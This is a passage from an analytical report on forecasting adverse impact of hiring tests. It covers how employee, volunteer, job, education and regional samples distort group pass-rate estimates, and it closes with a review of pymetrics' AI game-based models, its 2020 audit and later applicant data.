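If 25% of White candidates pass, the applicant d of 0.99 implies an impact ratio of about 0.19, and the employee d of 0.41 implies 0.56. With 200 Black applicants, an employer using the employee figure would forecast 28 passes but should expect about 10.

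The 0.99 and 0.41 come from different studies, with different tests and employers, and are based on fewer than 10,000 people. Their confidence intervals, 0.57 to 1.23 for applicants and 0.29 to 0.58 for employees, barely overlap. The air force result is better evidence of the effect of selection because it compares applicants and selected officers on one test. No other study in the collection made that comparison directly. The air force had used the test to choose the officers, so the restriction was probably direct. At the same pass mark, the two values imply ratios of 0.12 and 0.51. The Hispanic–White gap on the armed forces' general entrance test drops similarly, from 0.85 among applicants to 0.40 among recruits in training.

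With the two databases included, employees seem to have almost the same gap as applicants because the data pool workers from many jobs. Employees' scores are close together within a single job, but mixing jobs restores most of the spread and most of the gap. Roth and colleagues put d at 0.92 for employees compared across jobs and at 0.38 for those compared within one job, though the second figure comes from only 2,006 people. Applicants compared within one job had gaps larger than 0.38 at every level of job complexity. If a vendor finds a low impact ratio among one client's staff, the ratio will probably be even lower among that client's applicants.

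The same problem affects comparisons between types of test. Suppose an employer that hires on an ability test gives its staff both that test and a structured interview, to see whether the interview would have less adverse impact. Hiring has narrowed the range of ability scores directly and the range of interview scores only indirectly. The two will therefore look more alike in adverse impact than they would among applicants, and the employer may see little reason to switch. The opposite error can occur when a vendor measures its new test on employees and compares the result with the familiar d of 1.0, which comes from applicants. The new test can then look like a great improvement when it is not.

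Work samples have long been thought to show small Black–White score gaps, as Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2008) note in their meta-analysis of these gaps, *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection*. Much of the older evidence came from employees. Bobko and Roth (2013) reviewed the research on several types of test in *Reviewing, Categorizing, and Analyzing the Literature on Black-White Mean Differences*. They found that the gaps for work samples, assessment centres (a day or more of simulated tasks with trained observers) and biodata (scored questions about a person's past) were larger than the employee samples had suggested.

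Situational judgment tests, which ask candidates how they would handle a problem at work, may follow the same pattern. In one meta-analysis of how well they predict performance, 95% of the studies were of current employees. Even recent summaries mix applicant and employee samples. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, lists Black–White gaps for the main selection methods and italicizes those that do not clearly come from applicants. Its figure for job knowledge tests comes from employees because there was no meta-analysis of applicants. If a buyer ranks methods by their published gaps, the ranking may partly reflect differences between the samples.

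### Why employers still test their staff

Studies of current employees are much quicker than studies of applicants, and they make up about 80% of the studies in meta-analyses of selection methods. However, employees have drawbacks as stand-ins for applicants even when range restriction is mild. They are usually older and more experienced, a mismatch the Supreme Court criticised in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). They also have less reason to try hard or to present themselves favourably.

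Psychologists disagree about how much employee studies understate a test's ability to predict performance. For decades, meta-analysts raised the average correlation to allow for range restriction. They usually knew the spread of applicants' scores for only a few studies and applied the correction from those to the rest. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that this greatly overcorrects. One European meta-analysis of ability tests covered 120 studies but had information on restriction for only 20. Correcting for restriction and for errors in measuring performance raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. But 78% of the studies were of employees, whom the employers had probably hired on something other than the test.

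They made a similar objection to the best-known estimate for ability tests, a correlation of 0.51. That estimate was based on the assumption that hiring had cut the spread of scores to 0.67 of its original size. By their calculations, indirect restriction could do that only if employers had been extremely selective and had hired on a method that correlated at least 0.9 with the test. In 264 later studies of the same test battery, the spread was 0.94 of its original size. They recommended against correcting employee studies without credible information on the applicants, and lowered the estimate for ability tests to 0.31.

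Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed this. They argued that a correlation as high as 0.9 between the original basis for hiring and the new test is not implausible, that employers hiring 30% of applicants or fewer are not unusual, and that the 2021 paper had underestimated the restriction in employee studies because of its correction method. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) narrowed the disagreement in their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*. They favour correction where researchers have the applicant data, but say that most studies in a meta-analysis do not report how the employer chose its staff. They still regard severe restriction in employee studies as uncommon.

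The case against routine correction seems stronger for the old studies than for a vendor's new tests, because a correction taken from 20 studies of one kind is a poor guide to 100 of another. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues themselves expect more studies in which the new method closely resembles the old one, such as a game that measures cognitive ability among staff who were hired on a conventional ability test. If the two correlate at 0.9 and the employer hired half of its applicants, the spread on the game falls to 0.69 of its value among applicants, and a correction would matter. Le, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, have since tested a way to correct for indirect restriction when researchers do not know how far hiring has narrowed the spread of job performance, as is usually the case.

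The outcome of this dispute affects adverse impact because ability tests have the largest Black–White gap of the common methods. In the 2023 paper on selection systems, Sackett and colleagues combined six methods to predict performance. Leaving out the ability test cut the correlation from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on their revised ones, so an employer would lose little accuracy in predicting performance by dropping the test. Even if Sackett's side is right about the correlations, a vendor cannot conclude that employees' pass rates will hold for applicants. As the interview example showed, the gap between groups can be much smaller among employees than among applicants even when the spread of scores is only slightly smaller.

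### Paid volunteers

A company that builds an AI-scored interview or game needs many recordings or play-throughs to train its model before any employer uses the product. It can get them quickly by paying people to take part online. These volunteers have not been through an employer's selection, so their scores may vary more than employees' scores. Their effort and honesty are less certain, because they are usually paid the same whatever they score.

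Careless answers distort d more than they distort the ratio of the groups' pass rates. Suppose that among volunteers who try, group A averages 55 points on an ability test and group B averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so d is 0.5. One volunteer in five in each group clicks through at random and scores about 30, with a standard deviation of 5. Across all volunteers, d drops to 0.31. At a pass mark of 55, which the random clickers never reach, 40% of group A and 25% of group B pass. Group B's pass rate divided by group A's is 0.62, the same as among the volunteers who tried. A forecast from the d of 0.31 and group A's 40% pass rate would be 0.72. The ratio is also distorted if carelessness is more common in one group. For example, it falls to 0.55 if 10% of group A and 20% of group B click at random.

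On personality questionnaires, the main problem is that applicants, unlike volunteers, have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose volunteers from group A average 55 on a conscientiousness scale and those from group B 53, again with a standard deviation of 10. At a pass mark of 55, 50% and 42% pass, a ratio of 0.84. If applicants from both groups describe themselves 5 points more favourably, 69% and 62% pass and the ratio rises to 0.89. If group A adds 5 points and group B only 2, the ratio falls to 0.72. The vendor cannot learn from a trial on volunteers which of these to expect.

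A test need not predict less well because applicants exaggerate. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared existing customers of two large financial institutions with new applicants for their services, nearly 6,000 people, using the same assessment and the same measure of later behaviour. The applicants showed signs of managing the impression they made, yet the correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups. Correcting for range restriction would probably have made the estimate for applicants too high. The participants were consumers, not job seekers, and the study compared only correlations, so it does not show whether pass rates would also be similar. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the correlation does not change, but the share of people above a fixed mark can change a great deal.

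Volunteers differ from applicants in other ways too. An online panel consists of people with the time and equipment for small paid tasks. They may have no interest in the imaginary job and record the interview in a quiet room, while a real applicant may record one on a phone during a break. If volunteers supply both the training and test data, good results show only that the model works on other volunteers. A stricter test is to train the model on one group and score people from a different source, preferably real applicants.

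In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for enough studies to compare games and video interviews with older methods. They cited Hickman and colleagues (2022) on the automated scoring of recorded interviews as a promising way to adapt interviews to high-volume hiring.

A vendor can compare pass rates among real applicants more directly by adding the new test to a client's normal application process for a few weeks and withholding the scores from the people who make the hiring decisions. It does not have to wait for performance data. But if the employer tells applicants that the new test will not count, many will treat it as the paid volunteers do, and if it implies that the test will count, it misleads them.

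## Job type, education and region

A vendor that measures pass rates among real applicants avoids the problems of testing employees or volunteers. But those applicants may differ from an employer's own in the kind of job they wanted, their years of schooling or the state they lived in, and any of these can change the gap between groups. Researchers have measured the effect of job type fairly well, though mostly with a single ability test. The figures on education are hard to compare because they come from different tests at each level of schooling, and there is very little evidence on region.

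### Job type

People choose which jobs to apply for. Someone who disliked school may not apply to be a manager, and an advertisement that asks for a degree or five years' experience puts off many others. Applicants for one job therefore tend to have more similar test scores than the workforce as a whole. Racial groups also differ in which jobs they apply for, so a racial gap in scores measured across many jobs partly reflects differences between the applicants for those jobs.

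Suppose scores on an ability test have a standard deviation of 7 points for each group within each job. White applicants average 24 points for an office job and 20 for a warehouse job, while Black applicants average 19 and 15. The gap is 5 points in both jobs, so d is 0.71. If 70% of the White applicants but only 30% of the Black applicants apply for the office job, the averages across both jobs are 22.8 and 16.2. The pooled gap is then 6.6 points and d is 0.91, although d is still 0.71 within each job.

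Roth and colleagues looked for this effect in their 2001 meta-analysis. They sorted jobs by complexity, meaning how much information a worker has to process. They classed the jobs of machine operators, line workers and telephone operators as low in complexity, those of first-line supervisors and middle managers as medium, and those of upper managers and high-level technicians as high. The table shows the average Black–White gap among applicants for the same job, and the ratio of Black to White pass rates that each gap implies if 25% of White applicants pass. It also shows gaps in interview ratings from an earlier meta-analysis by Huffcutt and Roth (1998).

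| Job complexity | d on ability tests | Implied ratio | d in interview ratings | Implied ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| High | 0.63 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 1.12 |

The pooled Wonderlic d of 1.00, by comparison, implies a ratio of 0.19. An employer using a general ability test to hire supervisors can therefore expect a ratio well above 0.19 but still far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. For interviews, however, the type of job can determine whether the ratio is anywhere near that threshold.

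A new test for supervisors with a d of 0.65 is only a small improvement on the 0.72 for jobs of this kind, though it looks like a large one when compared with the familiar 1.0. Roth and colleagues had seen employers make the comparison with 1.0 for video tests and tests with spoken answers.

The ability-test figures are firmest for simple jobs, where they cover 64 jobs and about 126,000 applicants. The figure for medium-complexity jobs covers 18 jobs and 32,000 applicants, and the one for high-complexity jobs covers only two jobs and 4,884 applicants. Of these 84 jobs, 79 come from one Wonderlic database. Its applicants all took the same test, which is an advantage, but the pattern has had little confirmation elsewhere. The five studies that used other tests had 2,657 applicants in total. They gave a d of 0.86 for simple jobs and 0.60 for medium ones, though the confidence interval for the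 second figure runs from 0.15 to 0.87.

The interview figures follow the same pattern, probably in part because interview ratings correlate moderately with ability scores. But each employer ran its own interviews, and interviews for senior jobs may have covered different things from those for machine operators. Differences in the interviews, as well as in the applicants, may therefore help explain why the gap shrinks. The −0.09 for complex jobs comes from only 768 people. Even if half of them were Black, which would give the most precise estimate, the standard error would be about 0.07, so the true gap could easily be zero or slightly positive.

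#### Does the gap really differ between jobs?

The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued in 1980 that the ability gap between Black and White applicants should be about the same in every job, with a d of about 1.0. He thought the applicants for any job come from the same relative position within their own racial group, so if the White applicants are roughly the top third of White people on ability, the Black applicants are roughly the top third of Black people. Frank Schmidt, a prominent researcher on employment tests, told Roth and colleagues in 1999 that most people in the field thought a d of 1.0 applied at every level of job complexity.

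The disagreement is about what keeps people out of a job's applicant pool. If people compare themselves mainly with others of their own group, or if employers recruit in a way that has the same effect, the result is the pattern Jensen describes. If everyone must meet the same requirement, such as a licence or a hard qualifying exam, the gap between groups narrows before anyone applies, just as hiring strictly by test score cut d from 1.0 to 0.48 in the earlier example.

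The spread of scores helps to separate these two accounts. Sackett and Ostgaard (1994), in *Job-Specific Applicant Pools and National Norms for Cognitive Ability Tests*, compared the Wonderlic scores of applicants for 80 jobs with those of a large sample of applicants for many jobs. Except in the simplest jobs, the standard deviation for a single job was on average 10% smaller than in the large sample. On Jensen's account, the gap in points would be the same in every job, because both groups' applicants would come from matching parts of two score distributions of the same shape. The smaller standard deviation would then raise d from 1.0 to about 1.1 in the more complex jobs. The Wonderlic d for medium-complexity jobs is 0.73, so the gap in points must be roughly a third smaller than Jensen's account predicts.

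Jensen based his view on a database that the test's publishers had compiled in 1972. Roth and colleagues obtained the same database and averaged the gaps within jobs, giving larger samples more weight. The result was the decline from 0.86 to 0.73 to 0.63.

The confidence intervals for all three levels of complexity lie below 1.0 (the highest upper limit is 0.93), so the data contradict the claim that d is 1.0 in every job. The evidence that d keeps falling as jobs become more complex is weaker, because the intervals for simple jobs (0.80 to 0.93) and medium jobs (0.55 to 0.90) overlap considerably. The researchers also acknowledge that complexity may stand in for other differences between applicants, such as their social background. A buyer can rely on the gap within a single job being smaller than the pooled one, but can't rely much on the exact figure for a particular level.

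#### Changes over time and between tests

Most of the within-job figures describe people who applied for work half a century ago, and applicant pools have changed since. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, compared Wonderlic applicants across four waves of data, dated 1973 to 2014, and found that the scores of applicants for each occupation had become more alike. The *Supplementary Materials* list 21 occupations with data from every wave. The standard deviation fell in all 21, from an average of 7.5 points to 5.8, and among truck drivers it fell from 7.7 to 5.7. The researchers attribute the change to rising education and employers' growing use of degree requirements.

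The effect on d depends on how the gap in points changed. A gap of 5 points corresponds to a d of 0.66 with the old spread and 0.86 with the new one. If the same forces also brought the groups' averages closer together, d may have stayed the same or fallen. The supplement's tables don't break the pools down by race, so they can't show how d changed. Data from recent applicants for the same job would help an employer forecast an ability test's adverse impact today much better than the 2001 averages.

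Similar narrowing has appeared outside the United States. *Range shrinkage of cognitive ability test scores* (2010) covers 8,276 applicants for nine jobs in German government organisations. On two ability tests, the spread of scores for a single job was 10–12% below the national norms and 4–6% below the spread for all the government applicants together. The reduction was smaller for personality tests, only about 4% in *Job-specific applicant pools and national norms for personality scales*. People seem to sort themselves into jobs more by ability and schooling than by personality.

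Employers also use different tests for different jobs, and the type of test itself has a large effect on group gaps. *The relationship between cognitive-ability saturation and subgroup mean differences* (2017) compared many selection methods. The more closely a method's scores tracked reasoning ability, the larger its gaps tended to be. The correlation was 0.84 for Black–White gaps and 0.95 for Hispanic–White gaps. Among ability tests, narrower ones tend to have smaller gaps. Roth and colleagues cite a d of 0.54 for tests of short-term memory. If a vendor sells a reasoning game for analysts and a personality game for shop assistants, any difference in pass rates between the two jobs may be due to the games. A buyer who wants to give shop assistants the reasoning game will therefore learn little from the personality game's adverse impact ratio.

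Job type also affects gaps between men and women. Fabris and colleagues report that most field experiments find discrimination against women in jobs held mostly by men, and against men in jobs held mostly by women. A model that learns from past hiring decisions could reproduce both patterns. A vendor that had checked its model on applicants for nursing jobs would then know very little about how women applying for engineering jobs would fare.

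### Education

Applicants' schooling affects the gap because it is related to test scores and because employers often use it to decide who may take the test.

Roth and colleagues also collected Black–White gaps on general ability from people at several stages of education:

| People tested | d | Samples | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school students | 0.95 | 5 | 18,104 |
| College applicants | 0.98 | 13 | 2.9 million |
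| Enrolled college students | 0.69 | 7 | 1,953 |
| Graduate Record Exam (GRE) takers | 1.34 | 10 | 2.4 million |
| Takers of other graduate admissions tests | 1.17 | 13 | 11,604 |

The gap was almost the same for high school students and college applicants and was smaller only among students already in college, so it does not shrink steadily with education. The researchers had predicted a smaller gap among college applicants than in high school, because weaker students would not apply, and a larger one again among applicants to graduate school. There are two probable reasons for the smaller gap among college students. Colleges had selected them, partly on similar tests, which narrows the range of scores as hiring does. The studies also compared students within one college, which leaves out differences between colleges, much as a within-job comparison leaves out differences between jobs.

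Both effects weaken at the next stage. The GRE sample includes everyone who took the exam, from all colleges, so it again includes the differences between colleges. The GRE is also a harder test, designed to separate strong candidates from one another, and Roth and colleagues had expected this to widen the gap. Because the tests in the table differ as well as the people who took them, the figures don't show how much four more years of education would change the gap on a particular hiring test.

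These figures show how misleading a sample of students could be. A vendor might try a new test for graduate trainees on students at a single university. If 25% of White candidates pass, the d of 0.69 for students at one university implies an impact ratio of 0.35, while the d of 1.34 for GRE takers implies 0.09. An employer that recruits graduates nationally may have applicants more like the GRE takers, even though both groups have been to college.

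#### Degree requirements

An employer that requires a degree selects people before any of them takes its test. In nationally representative data, Berry, Gruys and Sackett (2006), in *Educational attainment as a proxy for cognitive ability in selection*, found that people with at least one year of college had noticeably higher ability scores than people chosen at random, both overall and within each of six occupational groups. The education rule therefore selected partly on ability, though it was a less efficient way to get high scorers than choosing people directly by ability score.

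The average scores of applicant pools fit this account. In Steel and Fariborzi's data, an occupation's average applicant score correlated with the level of education it calls for at between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the wave. They think the growing use of degrees as a stand-in for ability is extremely inefficient.

A degree requirement can make the test that follows it look better while making the whole hiring process worse. In the earlier example, 60% of people with degrees and 30% of people without them pass the test in both groups, and 70% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's have degrees.

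| | Group A hired or passed | Group B hired or passed | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test alone, open to everyone | 51% | 39% | 0.76 |
| Test, among degree holders | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Degree rule and test together | 42% | 18% | 0.43 |

A vendor that looks only at the people who take its test will report a ratio of 1.00 to an employer with a degree rule and 0.76 to an employer without one, even though the first employer turns away far more of group B. The first employer's own records may not show this either, because they leave out people who saw the requirement in an advertisement and decided not to apply.

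The Uniform Guidelines count an educational requirement as a selection procedure, so both it and any test need checking. The diploma rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* had a very large effect. According to HR-Guide's *EEO*, a web page on disparate impact cases, 34% of White men in the state had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men, a ratio of 0.35 for the diploma rule alone. These figures describe men in North Carolina around 1960, not the company's applicants, and the same rule would have a very different effect in most places today.

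Where applicants studied can matter as much as how many years they studied. Fabris and colleagues describe research showing that recruiters favour candidates who attended prestigious institutions and list particular extracurricular activities, both of which correlate with family wealth. If a résumé-scoring model learned from those recruiters, its impact ratio would depend on which universities the applicants attended. A vendor could match its sample to the employer's applicants on years of education and still get the wrong ratio.

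### Region

Location affects a hiring test's results because the mix of groups, schools and incomes varies from place to place, and many people cannot easily travel to jobs far from home. Discrimination has shaped where people live and which areas have good public transport, as Fabris and colleagues point out, so an employer's location partly determines the racial makeup of the people who can get to work there.

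The simplest regional difference is in the size of each group. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, counted the racial groups in 2019 US census data on working people. Black people made up 29.9% of the sample in Mississippi and 0.36% in Montana, where there were only 20. An employer whose applicants had the same make-up would get 100 Black applicants from about 330 applications in Mississippi but would need nearly 28,000 in Montana. A vendor cannot calculate a useful impact ratio for Black applicants from Montana alone, and a national figure will include almost no data from them. These small numbers would not matter if the gap between groups were the same everywhere.

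#### One test in 1,363 stores

The best direct evidence on whether score gaps between groups are the same across locations comes from *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004), a study of a US retailer with stores in 47 states. Applicants at all 1,363 stores took the same 100-question personality test for much the same job, a mixture of checkout work, stocking shelves and helping customers. The researchers had the scores of 189,067 people who applied in 2000 and 2001. They measured the gaps in standard deviations, first among all applicants, then among those in the same state, and then among those at the same store.

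| Applicants compared | Black–White gap | Hispanic–White gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole company | 0.192 | 0.121 |
| Same state | 0.183 | 0.148 |
| Same store | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Same store, allowing for income and racial make-up of applicants' home areas | 0.113 | 0.093 |

Comparing applicants only with others at the same store removes about a third of the company-wide Black–White gap. Applicants of all races tended to score lower at stores with many Black applicants. Comparing applicants within the same state barely changes the gap, so the variation that matters is between neighbourhoods and towns rather than between states. For Hispanic applicants, comparing within states widens the gap, because they more often applied in states where applicants in general scored well.

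These gaps are small, but the difference between them can still matter. The retailer strongly discouraged managers from hiring anyone in the bottom quarter of scores. Among White applicants, 79% scored above that level, compared with 72% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91. If the company had set a pass mark that only the top tenth of White applicants met, the formula from earlier would give a ratio of 0.70 with the company-wide gap and 0.80 with the gap inside stores. A vendor could then find adverse impact across the company while a typical store sat right on the four-fifths line.

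A single store could hardly have discovered this on its own, because the average store had about 139 applicants in the year, of whom 32 were Black.

The study's strength is that the employer, job and test were the same everywhere, so none of them can explain differences between places. But it used a personality test. Ability tests have a much larger Black–White gap, and place may matter more for them because they depend more on schooling. The researchers had no data on applicants' age or education. They also published the average gap within stores rather than a gap for each state, so the table cannot show whether the test had more adverse impact in Mississippi than in Minnesota.

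#### Models that move between states

State-by-state comparisons do exist for a different task, predicting income. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used US census data to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, schooling and occupation. A prediction of high income is the equivalent of passing a hiring test. With a model trained on the whole country, the rates of these predictions for White and Black people differed by 17.7 percentage points.

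The researchers then trained models on single states and ran them on the others. The difference in pass rates varied a great deal from state to state and could rise or fall. They also set a separate cut-off for each group so that White and Black people in the training state passed at the same rate. (US law forbids employers to do this with test scores.) An adjusted model could still pass the groups at unequal rates in another state. The difference in pass rates varied much less over time than between states. A national model trained on 2014 data had almost the same difference on data from each later year up to 2018, although it became slightly less accurate.

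Ghodsi and colleagues extended the comparison with 2019 data and a different measure, the gap in a model's error rate between racial groups. Models trained on one state and used in the others mostly had larger gaps than a model trained on the whole country. California's model was an exception, possibly because the state's sample is large and includes many people from each group. The model trained on Puerto Rico, where only 12% of people earned more than $50,000, also seemed to do well on one measure, but only because it tended to predict low incomes even for people who earned more. A hiring test that rejects nearly everyone can look fair in the same way.

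These experiments favour training vendors' models on people from many places, but they do not show that a national figure is reliable for any one place. The evidence is also indirect, because the models predict incomes, which reflect local wages and past discrimination, and the people in the census were not competing for a job. A state with a large gap in predicted incomes may not have a large gap on a reasoning test.

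#### Language and translation

Language may account for some regional differences. On employment tests other than the Wonderlic, Roth and colleagues found a Hispanic–White d of 0.40 for verbal ability and 0.28 for mathematics, and they cite earlier work noting that many Hispanic people in the US do not speak English well. Among college admissions tests, the ACT also had a larger d for verbal ability (0.61) than for mathematics (0.35), but on the SAT the two were almost equal. The researchers also wondered whether the gap differs between people of Puerto Rican and of Mexican descent. If it does, an average for all Hispanic applicants would fit New York and Texas differently, because the two groups are not spread evenly across the country.

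Fabris and colleagues cite studies in which US-based judges rated interviewees with standard American accents higher than those with international accents. If a vendor trains its scoring model on such ratings and tests it on a panel of native speakers, it could miss a gap that would quickly appear among applicants in a city with many immigrants.

Translating a test can create a gap between equally able groups. A common English word may have a rare Spanish equivalent, which makes any question that depends on it harder. For example, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the Spanish version is 3 points harder than the English one, and 60% of group B but nobody in group A takes it in Spanish. If a quarter of group A passes, only about 20% of group B does, and the impact ratio falls just below 0.8. A vendor that tried out only the English version would have found a ratio of 1.0.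 To catch the problem, the vendor has to check that people of equal ability score the same in both languages, which pass rates alone cannot show.

#### Racial categories

Racial categories change meaning from place to place, even within one country. Ghodsi and colleagues merged seven of nine census categories into "Other" because each had so few people. That group makes up 70.7% of their Hawaii sample and 37.2% of their Alaska sample. In Hawaii it consists largely of Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial people, while in Alaska it includes many Alaska Natives. If a vendor reported the same impact ratio for "Other" applicants in both states, the two figures would describe different people.

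Racial and ethnic categories used in one country may not exist in another. Britain's census distinguishes Black African from Black Caribbean people, and France generally restricts the collection of data on race. A US vendor's ratio for "Black applicants" has no exact counterpart in either country, and its ratio for Hispanic applicants would be almost meaningless in Mexico. A vendor selling abroad needs to find out which groups matter locally, perhaps migrants or speakers of a minority language, and measure those.

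There is little evidence on how hiring-test results vary by region. No published study seems to have given one test to applicants for the same job in several regions or countries and reported each group's pass rate in each place. The German research covers the spread of scores rather than gaps between ethnic groups, and Steel and Fariborzi left out 20 non-English studies to keep their data comparable with an older test given only in English. For AI screening, the 2026 study of pymetrics gives results by occupation, but there seems to be no comparable breakdown by region or education. An employer that receives a ratio measured in another state therefore has no published correction for it and can only ask the vendor for pass rates among applicants from its own area.

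## One vendor's figures on three sets of data

Few vendors let outsiders see how applicants fare on their tests. One exception is pymetrics, whose hiring tests are online games. University auditors examined its software in 2020, its own staff published pass rates for 60 models in 2023, and in 2026 Bommasani and colleagues analysed the applications to 1,746 positions mentioned earlier. The auditors and the company's staff reported impact ratios above 0.8, while the 2026 study found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten. All three analyses covered the same product, but they counted different people in different ways.

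### How pymetrics builds a model

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games on a computer or phone, and nobody wins or loses. The software records how each person plays and turns the record into measures of traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and altruism. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by four Northeastern University computer scientists and four pymetrics employees, explain how the company turns these measures into a hiring test:

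1. The employer chooses at least 50 current employees in the role, usually strong performers, and they play the games.
2. pymetrics draws a comparison group from its database of past players.
3. A data scientist trains a model to tell the employees from the comparison group. The training data include nothing about race or sex.
4. The data scientist runs the model on a reference set of past players who have stated their race and sex, and calculates the impact ratio of the group with the lowest pass rate.
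5. pymetrics releases the model only if this ratio is at least 0.8, both when the top half of scorers pass and when only the top 30% do. If no version qualifies, the company works with the employer to choose different employees as examples.
6. After release, pymetrics repeats the calculation on the people who actually apply, and replaces any model that fails.

A high score therefore means that a person plays the games much as the employer's chosen staff do. In the one project the auditors examined in full, the model ranks a current employee above a random past player about 72% of the time, but this does not show that high scorers do the job better.

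The people in the reference set are past applicants who played the games with a job at stake, so the company avoids the misleadingly small gaps found when an employer's staff are tested. But most of these applicants were applying for other jobs.

### How pymetrics chose the reference set

The reference set usually has more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each racial group. In 2020 pymetrics drew them more or less at random from over 600,000 past players and matched them to the job by language, by device (phone or web browser) and occasionally by region. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the full report on the audit by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, mentions no matching by type of job.

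The past players came from 191 countries, and about 40% were in the United States. The company's models covered 16 of the 23 main occupational groups in the US government's classification. Even a pool this varied can differ from the applicants for a particular job. Because pymetrics matched players mainly by language, it could have checked a model for clerks in Ohio partly on people who had applied for bank jobs in London.

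An advantage of equal numbers is that each of the five racial groups has about 2,000 people. If about half of each group passes, the chance error in the ratio of two groups' pass rates is only about 0.03. The company uses the same reference set to choose among versions of a model and to approve the chosen one, which favours versions that did well by luck. With so many people, luck should add only a few hundredths to the ratio.

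A mismatch between the reference set and the applicants can do more harm. Suppose a model passes 55% of the White people in the reference set and 46.8% of the Black people, a ratio of 0.85. If scores follow a normal curve, d is 0.21. Now suppose d is 0.35 among the applicants. The increase of 0.14 is as large as the difference in d that Roth and colleagues found on ability tests between simple jobs and jobs of medium complexity. If 55% of White applicants still pass, only 41% of Black applicants do, and the ratio is 0.75.

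In its marketing paper *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, pymetrics promises to build and test its models "on a diverse dataset" and explains that it checks them after release because the applicant pool "can highly impact" the results.

Applicants may differ from past players. The usual pass mark is the 50th percentile, but in the 2026 data pymetrics recommended 58% of a position's applicants on average. If the company calculates its percentiles from past players, the applicants must have scored higher than those players did.

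### What the Northeastern auditors checked

The Northeastern team did its audit in the summer of 2020. pymetrics gave the team the model-building code and the completed files for seven client projects, when the company had more than 600 in progress. The team received the underlying data for only one of the seven.

They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial groups, and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the check by using invented employee data, such as data with far too many white men. Each time, the software either produced no model or produced one that met the 0.8 threshold. The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an unchecked model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

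When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than other groups. The auditors tried six other ways of filling the gaps in the reference set, and the ratios for the company's model hardly changed. The model met the four-fifths rule at pass marks up to the 80th percentile, but the auditors make no such claim for an employer that takes only the top tenth.

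By prior agreement, the auditors did not question pymetrics' use of the four-fifths rule or its racial categories, and they did not examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They also did not investigate whether the games predict job performance, and they did not audit the models that pymetrics customised for particular clients or the checks it runs on real applicants after release.

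The audit therefore supports a narrow claim, that in 2020 the company's standard process produced models with a ratio of at least 0.8 in the reference set. The auditors noted that they could not directly audit whether the reference set resembled the people who would apply. Only players who fill in an optional survey can enter the set, which could distort it, but the auditors had some reassurance on this point. The company reported that over 75% of players filled in the survey, and an internal study of applicants to four clients found no sign that willingness to answer depended on race or sex. For the mix of jobs and places, the auditors relied on the checks after release, which they considered a reasonable safeguard but had not examined.

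pymetrics paid for the audit. Its contract with Northeastern University set the price at $104,465 in three instalments, the last due within 30 days of the project's completion. Wilson and colleagues report that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the team's web page, the lead auditor also promised not to work for a competitor, and pymetrics did not know in advance which tests the team would run. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could publish it, but it could not block unfavourable results. The payment seems less important than the agreement on scope, which kept the audit to the one population that pymetrics had chosen itself.

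### The company's own figures on applicants

In 2023 pymetrics' researchers published results for real applicants, which are a better test of the product than results for the reference set. They covered 60 models that 26 North American employers had commissioned from the company over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. About 400,000 people had applied for those jobs, an average of about 7,000 per model. The researchers counted everyone above the 50th percentile as passing.

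| Comparison | Models counted | Average impact ratio | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and White applicants | 52 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic and White applicants | 56 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Women and men | 60 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

They calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to models with more applicants from the minority group. This average avoids Simpson's paradox because it compares people scored by the same model, but it can still hide low ratios for individual models.

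If the Black–White ratios followed a normal curve with an average of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about 10%, or five of the 52, would be below 0.8. This estimate is rough because the weighting affects both the average and the standard deviation, chance accounts for some of the spread, and some of the low ratios might not be statistically significant. But the company's own table is quite compatible with adverse impact in several of its models.

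The researchers left out any group that made up less than 2% of a model's applicants, or fewer than 140 people in a typical pool of 7,000. This excluded eight of the 60 models from the Black–White comparison. Those models were for the jobs Black people were least likely to apply for, and their ratios are unknown. Race and sex came from a voluntary survey, which an average of 85% of applicants completed.

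The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single company's product and had no other test taken by the same applicants to compare with the games. They estimated each model's accuracy by training it on 80% of the employees and testing whether it could recognise the other 20%. They call for future studies of how well the models predict performance.

### The same product, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues had data on far more employers (156), covering December 2018 to December 2022. Their pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, but 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) showed adverse impact after correction for multiple comparisons.

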